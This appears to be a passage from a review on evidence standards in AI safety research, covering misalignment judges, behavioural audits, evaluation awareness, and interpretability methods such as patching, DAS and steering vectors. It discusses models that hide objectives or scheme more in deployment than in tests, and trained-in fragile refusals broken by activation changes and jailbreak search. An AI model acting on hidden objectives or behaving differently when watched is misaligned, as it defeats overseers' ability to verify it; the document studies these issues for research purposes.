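The judge is another source of error. *Position* (2026), which calls for stronger evidence in research on misalignment, tested how much small changes in scoring affect the measured rate of misalignment. On one legal dataset, counting answers with an alignment score of exactly 30 as misaligned raised the rate from 26.9% to 42.0%. On another dataset, replacing GPT-4o mini with GPT-5 mini as the judge raised the rate from 3.7% to 8.0% for the same answers.

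Asking the same judge repeatedly helps little. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that, on one benchmark, ten ratings from a single model were equivalent to fewer than two independent ratings. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) instead averages results from two judges from different model families, and checks whether its ranking of models changes under 15 combinations of cut-offs.

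Comparisons between models are usually more reliable than individual rates. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026), moving the cut-off from 20 to 40 changed the average effect of an intervention from −1.6 to −6.7 percentage points. But misalignment fell in nearly all of the 75 training runs, whichever cut-off the researchers used.

### Designs that separate mechanisms

Researchers can separate many explanations without reading activations. Each design in the table tests two explanations that predict different rates.

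| Design | Explanations | Predicted results |
|---|---|---|
| Placebo prompt | The prompt works through its meaning, or any fixed prompt works | The placebo does nothing, or it works as well as the real prompt |
| Cue sweep | The trait is gone, or it is tied to the training context | The rate stays low for every cue, or it rises as prompts become more like the training data |
| Dose-response | The training data cause the trait, or the test prompt does | The rate rises with the share of bad data, or it is the same even with none |
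| Relearning speed | The knowledge or trait is gone, or it is suppressed | It returns as slowly as a new model would learn it, or faster |
| Restoring instruction | The ability is lost, or the model doesn't use it by default | The instruction has little effect, or the ability returns |

In tests of inoculation prompting, placebo prompts made of irrelevant sentences suppressed traits in some setups but not in others. A good placebo matches the real prompt in length, position and how fixed it stays during training, so that only the meaning differs.

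In a cue sweep, researchers change one element of a prompt at a time. Dubiński and colleagues did this with the GPT-4o model they had trained partly on poisonous fish recipes. None of the model's answers were misaligned when the user said they were bored on a road trip, but 8.7% were when it was a fishing trip. Only 1.4% were misaligned when the user asked it to choose historical figures for a seafood dinner party, so a cue's effect also depends on the question it appears in.

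Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026), in *The Evaluation Differential*, recommend starting with a prompt that contains several cues and removing them one by one. This method can miss cues that work only in combination. They also require the judge to score the same answer equally in every context. Otherwise, a judge that marks down answers formatted as code could make a coding cue seem to cause misalignment.

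Dose-response experiments vary the share of harmful training data. Under the coding prompt, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 31.2% of the time when insecure code made up 20% of its training mix, and 43.3% when it made up 90%. For GPT-4o, the rate rose only from 22.3% to 25.0%, so most of the effect was already present at the lower dose. On some questions, misalignment peaked at an intermediate dose and then fell. Dubiński and colleagues trained six models at each of three doses and found that this pattern was not noise. The average rate can therefore rise smoothly even when a larger dose lowers the rate on some questions.

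Relearning tests require permission to train the model but no access to its activations. As the unlearning experiments showed, they also need a comparison model that never had the knowledge. Jiang and colleagues ran a similar test on refusals, comparing three safety-trained models with versions they had deliberately given fragile refusals. After five steps of fine-tuning on harmful answers, the fragile versions complied with at least 80% of harmful test requests. The originals took 10 to 25 steps on average to reach that level. The researchers checked only every five steps, so the smallest gap, five steps, is the smallest they could have detected. But the fragile version was faster in every paired run, and it was still faster when the harmful data came from a source not used to build it.

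### Advice-giving in GPT-5

An example of a restoring instruction comes from emotional support, where users often want someone to listen rather than give advice. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 49 models in three-turn conversations about problems such as grief and loneliness. A model judge scored them from 1 to 10 on nine scales, including "advice restraint", or knowing when not to give advice. GPT-5 scored 2.44 points lower than GPT-4.1 on advice restraint (95% interval 1.67 to 3.17). The average over all nine scales fell by only 0.32, so the average alone would not have revealed this change.

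The researchers then repeated 30 scenarios with an added instruction to reflect and validate the user's feelings, and not to give advice unless asked. GPT-5's score rose by 3.46 points to 9.32, higher than GPT-4.1's score without the instruction. GPT-4.1 gained only 0.75 points, and the interval for that gain included zero. Huang and colleagues conclude that GPT-5's ability was "suppressed, not lost".

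This result is strong evidence that GPT-5 can hold back advice. If it had lost that ability, the instruction should have made little difference. The original scores came from an Anthropic model, but two judges from other companies also found clear gains of 1.67 and 1.50 points. The size of the recovery is therefore much less certain than its direction.

The instruction also told GPT-5 what the judge would reward. Knowing when not to give advice involves recognising what a user wants, but a model that can't recognise this could still score well by following a general rule. A stricter test would include users who clearly want advice but don't ask for it directly. If GPT-5 gave them advice, that would be better evidence that it can judge when to hold back.

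Huang and colleagues call the suppression training-induced, and suspect that training for helpfulness went too far. They are right to present this cause as a hypothesis, because GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 may differ in many ways besides their helpfulness training, and the instruction could restore an unused ability regardless of why the model wasn't using it. To test the hypothesis, OpenAI could train versions of one model with different amounts of reward for helpfulness and compare how often they give unwanted advice.

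### The dispute over behavioural audits

Laws and official guidelines increasingly call for evidence from developers that their models have no hidden objectives. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that behavioural tests can't provide it. A model whose hidden objective stays hidden throughout a test leaves the same record as a model that never had one, so the likelihood ratio is 1. Seth and Sankarapu do accept behavioural evidence that a model has a certain capability, or that its bias stays within a stated limit.

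*When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) makes a similar argument about models that can distinguish tests from deployment, and recommends adding internal measurements. But in the paper's experiments, those measurements did not always match behaviour. A training method meant to stop models from representing whether they were in a test sometimes suppressed the hidden misbehaviour even though a probe could still detect the test setting.

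Mahran (2026) proves a more general limit in *What Lies Beyond Perception*. A model that can't tell two inputs apart must give both the same answer, so it will fail on at least one if they require different answers, but a model that can tell them apart may answer as though it couldn't. Behavioural tests can therefore establish a minimum for what a model can distinguish, but never a maximum. The proof shows that perfect concealment is possible in principle, not that a real model could work out how to achieve it. Probes have a similar limit, because a model may represent two inputs differently even when a probe gives the same reading for both.

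A model can pass standard tests and still have a serious weakness. Jiang and colleagues trained models to comply with harmful requests whenever a fixed vector was added at one middle layer. These fragile models matched the originals in refusals and on a probe. The researchers then searched for small changes to the activations at that layer that would make each model comply. They succeeded on 54% to 86% of prompts with the fragile models and on 3% to 48% with the originals. Random changes worked on at most 12%.

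This is good evidence against relying on a fixed set of prompts, but weaker evidence that auditors must look inside the model. The probe also missed the problem, but counting harmful answers during fine-tuning revealed it. An automated search for jailbreak text, tried only on the Llama models, broke the fragile version on 13 of 25 requests and the original on 4. That search uses the model's gradients, but the attack it produces is ordinary text. Jiang and colleagues also ran their tests on four released safety-trained models and found no comparably large weakness, so they present their fragile models as proof that the problem can exist, not that it is common.

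Vishwarupe and colleagues argue that behaviour should remain the main evidence in an audit, because safety claims concern what models do. They propose measuring the difference

ED = P_T − P_D,

where P_T is the rate of a behaviour in test-like contexts and P_D is its rate in contexts that resemble deployment. Suppose a developer promises that a model will scheme in at most 10% of deployed conversations, and tests find a rate of 5%. If ED is −20 percentage points, the rate in deployment is 25%, and the promise is false despite the good test result.

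An overall average can't show whether a trait depends on context. If half the prompts are test-like, a model that shows the trait on all of those prompts and no others averages 50%, and so does a model that shows it half the time on every kind of prompt.

In this approach, internal measurements are supporting evidence. Anthropic's method for translating activations into text found signs of test recognition on 26% of problems in a coding benchmark, compared with under 1% of real conversations. Vishwarupe and colleagues point out that the researchers did not measure behaviour in matched deployment-like contexts. A model can recognise a test and still behave as it would elsewhere. Outside auditors can also measure behaviour through a public interface, whereas internal evidence usually requires the developer's cooperation.

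Vishwarupe and colleagues accept that a difference in behaviour does not identify its mechanism. A more serious difficulty is that auditors need prompts the model treats as real use. If the model treats both sets of prompts as tests, ED could be close to zero even though the model would behave much worse after release. Vishwarupe and colleagues would call the claim undetermined when auditors can't build a convincing deployment-like context.

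Much of the disagreement is about which claims an audit should try to support. Behavioural tests can support a claim about how often a model misbehaves under stated conditions, and both papers would limit claims to what the evidence supports. Seth and Sankarapu still want internal evidence about hidden objectives, though they say interpretability is not yet mature enough to settle the question alone. They would change their position if evaluators routinely caught hidden objectives before release from behaviour alone, or if trials showed that internal measurements were no better than good behavioural tests at distinguishing aligned models from well-disguised misaligned ones.

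## The evidence a mechanistic claim needs

Auditors who ask for internal evidence about hidden objectives need to know when they can trust it. A probe can detect information that the model never uses, and a patch can affect the output through a path that is normally inactive. Even a sound measurement may fit several explanations.

### Information the model does not use

In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) report that a linear probe could read the moral framing of a question from a pretrained model's activations, even though the framing had no measurable effect on the model's verdicts. The framing lay along a direction nearly perpendicular to the one that determined the verdicts. A developer would therefore have no reason to erase the framing to make the verdicts less sensitive to it.

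Ablation tests whether a model depends on a component, but it can give the wrong idea of what the component does. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, gave the small model Qwen3-0.6B two-option questions about capital cities. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero cut the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. Yavuz then replaced the selected neurons' values with their values from other questions, and the preference hardly changed, because the values were nearly the same whatever the question. The model depended on these neurons, but they held no detectable information about a particular capital such as Paris, so the ablation result alone is not good evidence that they help the model recall capitals.

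### The dispute over dormant pathways

A concept may occupy only a small part of an activation, so researchers often patch only one direction in it. They can look for that direction with distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction until patching along it changes the output as intended. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) argued that this search can create a mechanism that the model doesn't normally use.

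They illustrated the problem with a network that turns an input x into three hidden values and then an output y:

h = (x, 0, x)

y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃

The output always equals the input, and the input reaches the output only through h₃. The value h₁ varies with the input but has no effect on the output, so it is disconnected. The value h₂ is dormant because it could affect the output but is always zero.

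Suppose a researcher runs the network on 1 and patches in the result of a run on 5, but only along the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂. The patch adds 2 to both h₁ and h₂, which changes the hidden state from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2·2 + 1 = 5, the same as if the researcher had patched h₃. The difference in h₁, which is disconnected from the output, has activated h₂, which is normally dormant. Anyone looking only at the output would wrongly conclude that this direction normally carries the input.

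Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small, which can complete a sentence with the recipient's name. If a sentence mentions Mary and John and then has John handing over some milk, the model adds "Mary". They patched in activations from sentences with the two names in the opposite order and measured how much this reduced the model's preference for the right name. A 100% reduction means the model has no preference on average, and a reduction above 100% means it prefers the wrong name.

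| What they patched | Inside one MLP layer | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |
| One direction, found by DAS | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |

Patching one direction in the MLP layer removed almost half of the preference, although patching the whole layer slightly strengthened it. Most of the direction's effect disappeared when the part that later layers cannot read was removed. A direction in the residual stream kept most of its effect after the same removal, and further experiments supported the view that the model uses that direction.

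*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) objects to the word "illusion". It applies the test in the last row of the table to h₃, which everyone agrees carries the signal in the small network. Removing the disconnected part of h₃ leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching with this vector gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5. The test therefore seems to reject a correct explanation.

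This counterexample depends on the length of the vector. Patching along a direction normally uses a vector of length 1, and if (0, 0.4, 0.2) is scaled up to that length, the output is 5 again. Scaling therefore removes the loss, although Wu and colleagues say in a footnote that it would make the loss worse. But the misleading direction also gives 5 after the same treatment, because this network's output depends on only one direction. So the small network can't show whether the test works, and the GPT-2 results matter more.

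Wu and colleagues are unconvinced by those results too. Patching the direction in the MLP layer changed GPT-2's answer in only 4.2% of cases, and they interpret this as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues prefer the graded score because several components often share a signal, and a component that shifts half the preference matters even if it rarely changes the answer alone.

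Wu and colleagues add that they would regard well-supported cases as "evidence of latent causal structure rather than a worrisome illusion". A dormant path is a real property of a network, and it matters when asking what an attacker could make the model do, but it doesn't explain what the model did before the patch. For that question, the −8% for the whole layer is more informative than the 46.7% for the direction. The layer may still carry two signals that normally cancel. Makelov and colleagues consider this unlikely, because their results suggest that such pairs would have to exist in every MLP layer between two components that communicate.

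### Learned directions that outperform the whole activation

Even in the residual stream, the learned direction had a larger effect than the whole activation that contains it. Tanyel and Ayvaz explain how this can happen. If an activation is split into perpendicular parts, then for small changes

effect of the whole = effect of one part + effect of the rest.

Patching part of a model's state can have a larger effect than patching all of it only if the rest of the state has an opposing effect. In one test on film reviews, patching Qwen2.5-0.5B's entire final state had exactly the same effect as switching the review. Patching one learned direction had three times that effect, so the rest of the state must have an opposing effect about twice as large as that of switching the review.

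DAS usually rewards a direction for moving the output further, even beyond where the new input would move it. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained the direction to match the effect of patching the whole state, most of the excess disappeared. They conclude that a larger learned effect is not stronger evidence, and recommend reporting the effect of patching the whole state at the same place for comparison, which requires no training and only a few runs of the model.

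Most refusal and persona vectors are differences between averages. One paper's analysis implies that patching along such a vector should show no excess under certain conditions, but the paper did not test steering or ablation. It also raises the possibility that an edit trained to remove a behaviour suppresses it through a path the model doesn't normally use for that behaviour, and leaves the original path intact. This would matter for safety training, but nobody has tested it yet.

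### Several explanations for the same data

Evidence identifies an explanation when it rules out the alternatives. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives two reasons it may fail to do this. Underspecification, where many explanations predict the same observations, mainly affects probes and sparse autoencoders. Overdetermination, where the network itself has several pathways that could each produce the behaviour, mainly affects ablation and patching. Allowing fewer kinds of explanation can reduce underspecification, but overdetermination calls for more precise interventions.

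Yavuz measured overdetermination directly in a second experiment. To answer a question about *The Lion King*, a model had to identify the main character, Simba, before it could reach the final answer, Scar. Yavuz copied the activations of 12 neurons from a simpler question whose answer was Simba, and the model then preferred "Simba" to "Scar". Across similar questions in three small models, the preference switched to the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases. Copying the activations of 12 random neurons never caused this switch.

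Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of a group of 12 neurons. For the *Lion King* question, as few as four neurons were enough to cause the switch in one model, seven in another and eight in the third. In 17 of the 28 successful cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each cause the switch. Neither was necessary, so a researcher who found only one would have been wrong to call it *the* mechanism. Patching in values from an unrelated question also weakened the right answer considerably, so part of the effect came from disrupting that answer rather than supplying "Simba". As Yavuz notes, *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) had already found multiple valid explanations in small networks trained on toy tasks.

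Steering vectors have a similar problem. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, approximate the change in a model's output scores as J·v, where v is the steering vector and the matrix J describes how the output responds to small changes in the activation. If later layers ignore some direction v₀, then J·v₀ = 0 and

J·(v + v₀) = J·v.

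If later layers ignore some direction on every prompt, infinitely many vectors would steer the model identically, and its outputs could not show which of them represents the concept. This argument holds only while steering is weak enough for the approximation to be accurate.

The experiments are less convincing than the algebra. Venkatesh and Kurapath added random perpendicular vectors of length 1 to steering vectors for five traits, such as politeness, and the trait scores barely changed. But if a steering vector has length 10, the addition turns it by only about six degrees. In another test, two sentiment vectors pointed in partly opposite directions (cosine −0.54) and gave similar scores. This could mean that many vectors work equally well, but two vectors that hardly affect sentiment would also give similar scores. The refusal experiments are better evidence because their vectors had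 large effects and still pointed in quite different directions.

### Tests against random networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and found "activity" that appeared to track the people's emotions. They had made thousands of comparisons without correcting for chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* repeats the exercise with BERT, an older language model, with all its weights set to random values. A probe still did better than chance at predicting whether film reviews were favourable, and some individual correlations looked significant. Someone who checks 600 correlations at the usual 5% threshold should expect about 30 to pass by chance.

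Correcting for the number of comparisons deals with those correlations but not necessarily with the probe. A random network's activations still carry traces of the input words, and a word like "awful" helps predict an unfavourable review. Researchers can control for this by running the same analysis on a copy with random weights and counting only the difference, as with the untrained copy of Pythia-70M in the work on memorised text. They can also randomise a single block of the network or use an earlier training checkpoint, depending on what they want to rule out. For a claim about unlearning, a model that never learned the facts is a stricter comparison than a random one.

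Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised parts of the sparse autoencoder instead of the language model. They first built artificial activations from 3,200 known features. In the more realistic of two settings, four types of sparse autoencoder explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, and the best recovered 43%. They then trained autoencoders on real activations with some parts fixed at random values, or allowed to move only a limited distance from them. These autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 for causal editing, while fully trained ones scored 0.90 and 0.72.

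The least restricted version could still learn a good deal, because a vector with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its random starting point can have 36% of its squared length in a learned direction. The results show that a high score on these tests is weak evidence that an autoencoder has found meaningful features in a language model, but they don't show that language models lack such features.

### Association, intervention and counterfactual

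Joshi and colleagues use three levels from the theory of causality to match claims with evidence, and illustrate them with refusal. At the level of association, researchers ask whether an activation h predicts refusal:

p(refusal | h) ≠ p(refusal)

A successful probe supports the claim that refusal can be read from a layer, but not that the layer produces the refusal.

At the level of intervention, researchers set the activation to a new value h′ and compare refusal rates:

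p(refusal | do(h := h′)) ≠ p(refusal)

Here "do" means the researchers set the activation's value rather than waiting for it to occur. A difference shows that changing this activation changes refusal on the prompts tested. It doesn't show that the activation is the model's only refusal mechanism, or that the effect extends to new jailbreaks.

The counterfactual level concerns a particular event, such as whether a model that was jailbroken by one prompt would have refused if the activation had been h′. Joshi and colleagues place necessity at this level because necessity concerns what would have happened without the component. They consider such claims very hard to verify.

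Mechanistic claims are easier to test in a neural network than in a patient, because researchers can rerun the same prompt with the same random choices and change one activation. Choosing the replacement value is harder. Yavuz's capital-city neurons looked important when their activations were replaced with zero, but unimportant when they were replaced with a typical value. Researchers must also decide whether to let backup components respond to the change. Calling a component "necessary" therefore means little unless the paper specifies the replacement value and what was held fixed.

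Joshi and colleagues found that about half of published claims could be read too strongly. This estimate calls for some caution because language models did most of the coding, and the share falls from 53.5% to 47.0% if phrases such as "the circuit" are counted only as names.

### An audit of unstated assumptions

*Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (Lin and Liu, May 2026) examined ten well-known interpretability papers. None had a section setting out the assumptions under which its evidence would identify a cause. Six discussed some assumptions, and none fully tested whether its causal claim could be false. Eight at least partly substituted a measure of success for an argument about causes. For instance, a patching study might report how much the output changed without considering whether the patch had activated a dormant pathway.

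Two coders then assessed 30 papers and again found no dedicated section. Between 19 and 26 of the papers substituted a measure of success for an argument, depending on how the researchers resolved the coders' disagreements. The coders agreed only weakly on how much each paper disclosed (Cohen's kappa 0.26, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

The larger audit adds less evidence than its size suggests because the coders saw only titles, abstracts and basic details such as the venue. An abstract can't show whether the main text has a section on assumptions, so the evidence about main texts comes mostly from the first ten papers. One person coded those papers, and they were not a random sample. Even in a random sample, finding no such section in ten papers would be compatible with a true rate of up to 26%.

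The proposed norm doesn't depend on these counts. Lin and Liu ask researchers to do five things:

1. State in the abstract whether the claim is causal or only an association.
2. Name the method that is supposed to identify the cause.
3. List the assumptions, with reasons for believing each.
4. Test each core assumption, show how the result changes without it, or say what finding would count against it.
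5. Explain how the conclusions would change if the main assumptions failed.

For activation patching, the assumptions include that the chosen components cover all the relevant pathways, that patching doesn't activate other pathways, and that the output measure captures the behaviour. The original account of DPO would have had to state that lower activation of toxic neurons produces most of the fall in toxicity. An obvious test would then have been to patch those neurons alone, and the account failed that test when other researchers ran it. Lin and Liu accept that such sections could become boilerplate, and they exempt papers that describe their results without causal language.

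### Minimum evidence for each claim

The table applies these lessons to explanations of safety interventions. The standards are separate, so a mechanism can meet one and fail another.

| Claim | Minimum evidence | Cases that met or failed it |
|---|---|---|
| A correlate exists | It predicts the behaviour on new examples, and does so better than in a random or never-taught model, after allowing for the number of layers searched | Met by probes for invented birth cities. Less certain for hidden-state similarity after inoculation prompting, because of how the layer was chosen |
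| It is necessary | Replacing it with ordinary values removes the effect, even with likely backups disabled | Partly met by RMU's injected vector, whose removal restored much of the biology score. Failed by overlap with the refusal direction, whose removal left most of the side effects |
| It is sufficient | Making only this change in the untreated model reproduces the effect, and random changes of the same size do not | Met by reversing the training signal along the evil vector. Failed by setting that signal to zero, the shift seen under inoculation |
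| It covers a stated share | Researchers divide the effect of the proposed mechanism alone by the whole effect, and report the uncertainty and the output measure | Met by refusal circuits, for preferences between next tokens. Failed by toxic neurons as the main explanation of DPO |
| It is specific | Related behaviour stays the same, including under jailbreaks, and meaningful control vectors don't have the same effect | Failed by vectors against false refusals, and by the GLM-5 evaluation vector when a book-shelf vector matched it |
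| It predicts new cases | Researchers write down predictions before testing new prompts, traits or models, and most prove right | Partly met by the gradient measurement for preventative steering, which predicted some effects across traits but not how well each was prevented |

No row of the table requires the mechanism to be unique. A claim to have found "the" circuit would also need a search for alternatives, such as Yavuz's test of every subset. Testing every subset is practical for 12 neurons but not for 100, which have about 10³⁰ subsets.

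The last row comes closest to an ordinary scientific test. Barez and colleagues report growing calls for reproducible, falsifiable interpretability claims. Making a prediction in advance also guards against choosing whichever layer, vector or cut-off happened to fit best.

A claim that knowledge has been removed from a model needs further evidence, because the knowledge can return after the test or survive outside the model. In *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) ask whether the targeted information has little influence, whether other information and skills survive, and whether the result withstands recovery attempts, lasts through later updates and covers every place where the information is stored. For example, the model behind a bank's chatbot might have lost clients' home towns, but the chatbot could still look them up in a connected database.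 If researchers skip a required test, Xu, Du and colleagues treat the claim as unsupported, whatever the other results.

### The pragmatic objection

Neel Nanda and colleagues argued in 2025 that researchers should judge interpretability by its usefulness. As Joshi and colleagues summarise the position, researchers should choose measurable tasks on which success would advance a larger goal, such as catching deception, and judge methods by the results. They need not establish the one true mechanism first. The frozen autoencoders give this view some support, since a trained instrument and a partly random one scored nearly the same on internal measures of quality. Identifying a mechanism fully can also take far more effort than checking whether an intervention works.

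Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a practice task matters only if it carries over to the real one. Two internal explanations may both predict success in practice but predict different behaviour in deployment, in which case a developer can't tell from the practice result what to expect. They cite probes built on sparse autoencoders that worked on their training distribution but failed on others. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) similarly warns that steering may suppress visible symptoms without changing the underlying computation.

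The reply is right about the risk, but identifying the mechanism isn't the only protection against it. If developers know which new conditions matter, they can test the intervention there directly. An explanation is more valuable when they can't list those conditions, as when a hidden cue triggers the behaviour. The objection that these standards demand too much work also applies to some more than others. Random baselines and whole-state patches take little work, while proving that no alternative mechanism exists may be impossible in a large model. The amount of evidence required should depend on the decision it will inform.

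A monitor that flags conversations for human review can rely on a correlate, even one the model doesn't use, provided that the developer has measured the monitor's misses and false alarms on realistic traffic. The developer should check the probe again after any further training, particularly if the training penalised what the probe detects.

Evidence of sufficiency and specificity is usually enough for a steering vector in a chatbot that the developer hosts. The developer can watch the chatbot's behaviour and withdraw the vector if something goes wrong, so it is less important to know whether the model relies on that direction without steering. A team that wants to redesign its training around a mechanism should ask how much of the improvement the mechanism explains. If a group of neurons accounts for only 3% of it, training those neurons better is unlikely to achieve much.

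A developer who plans to block a dangerous behaviour by disabling one mechanism needs evidence that the mechanism is necessary for the behaviour, since any backup would leave the behaviour available. If the developer also intends to release the weights, they need the fuller evidence required to show removal.

Deciding whether to rely on good test results in untested situations requires the strongest evidence. The explanation has to substitute for the missing tests, so it should already have predicted new cases correctly and passed strict tests of specificity. Experiments that steer evaluation awareness are meant to inform this decision, but they do not yet meet either standard.
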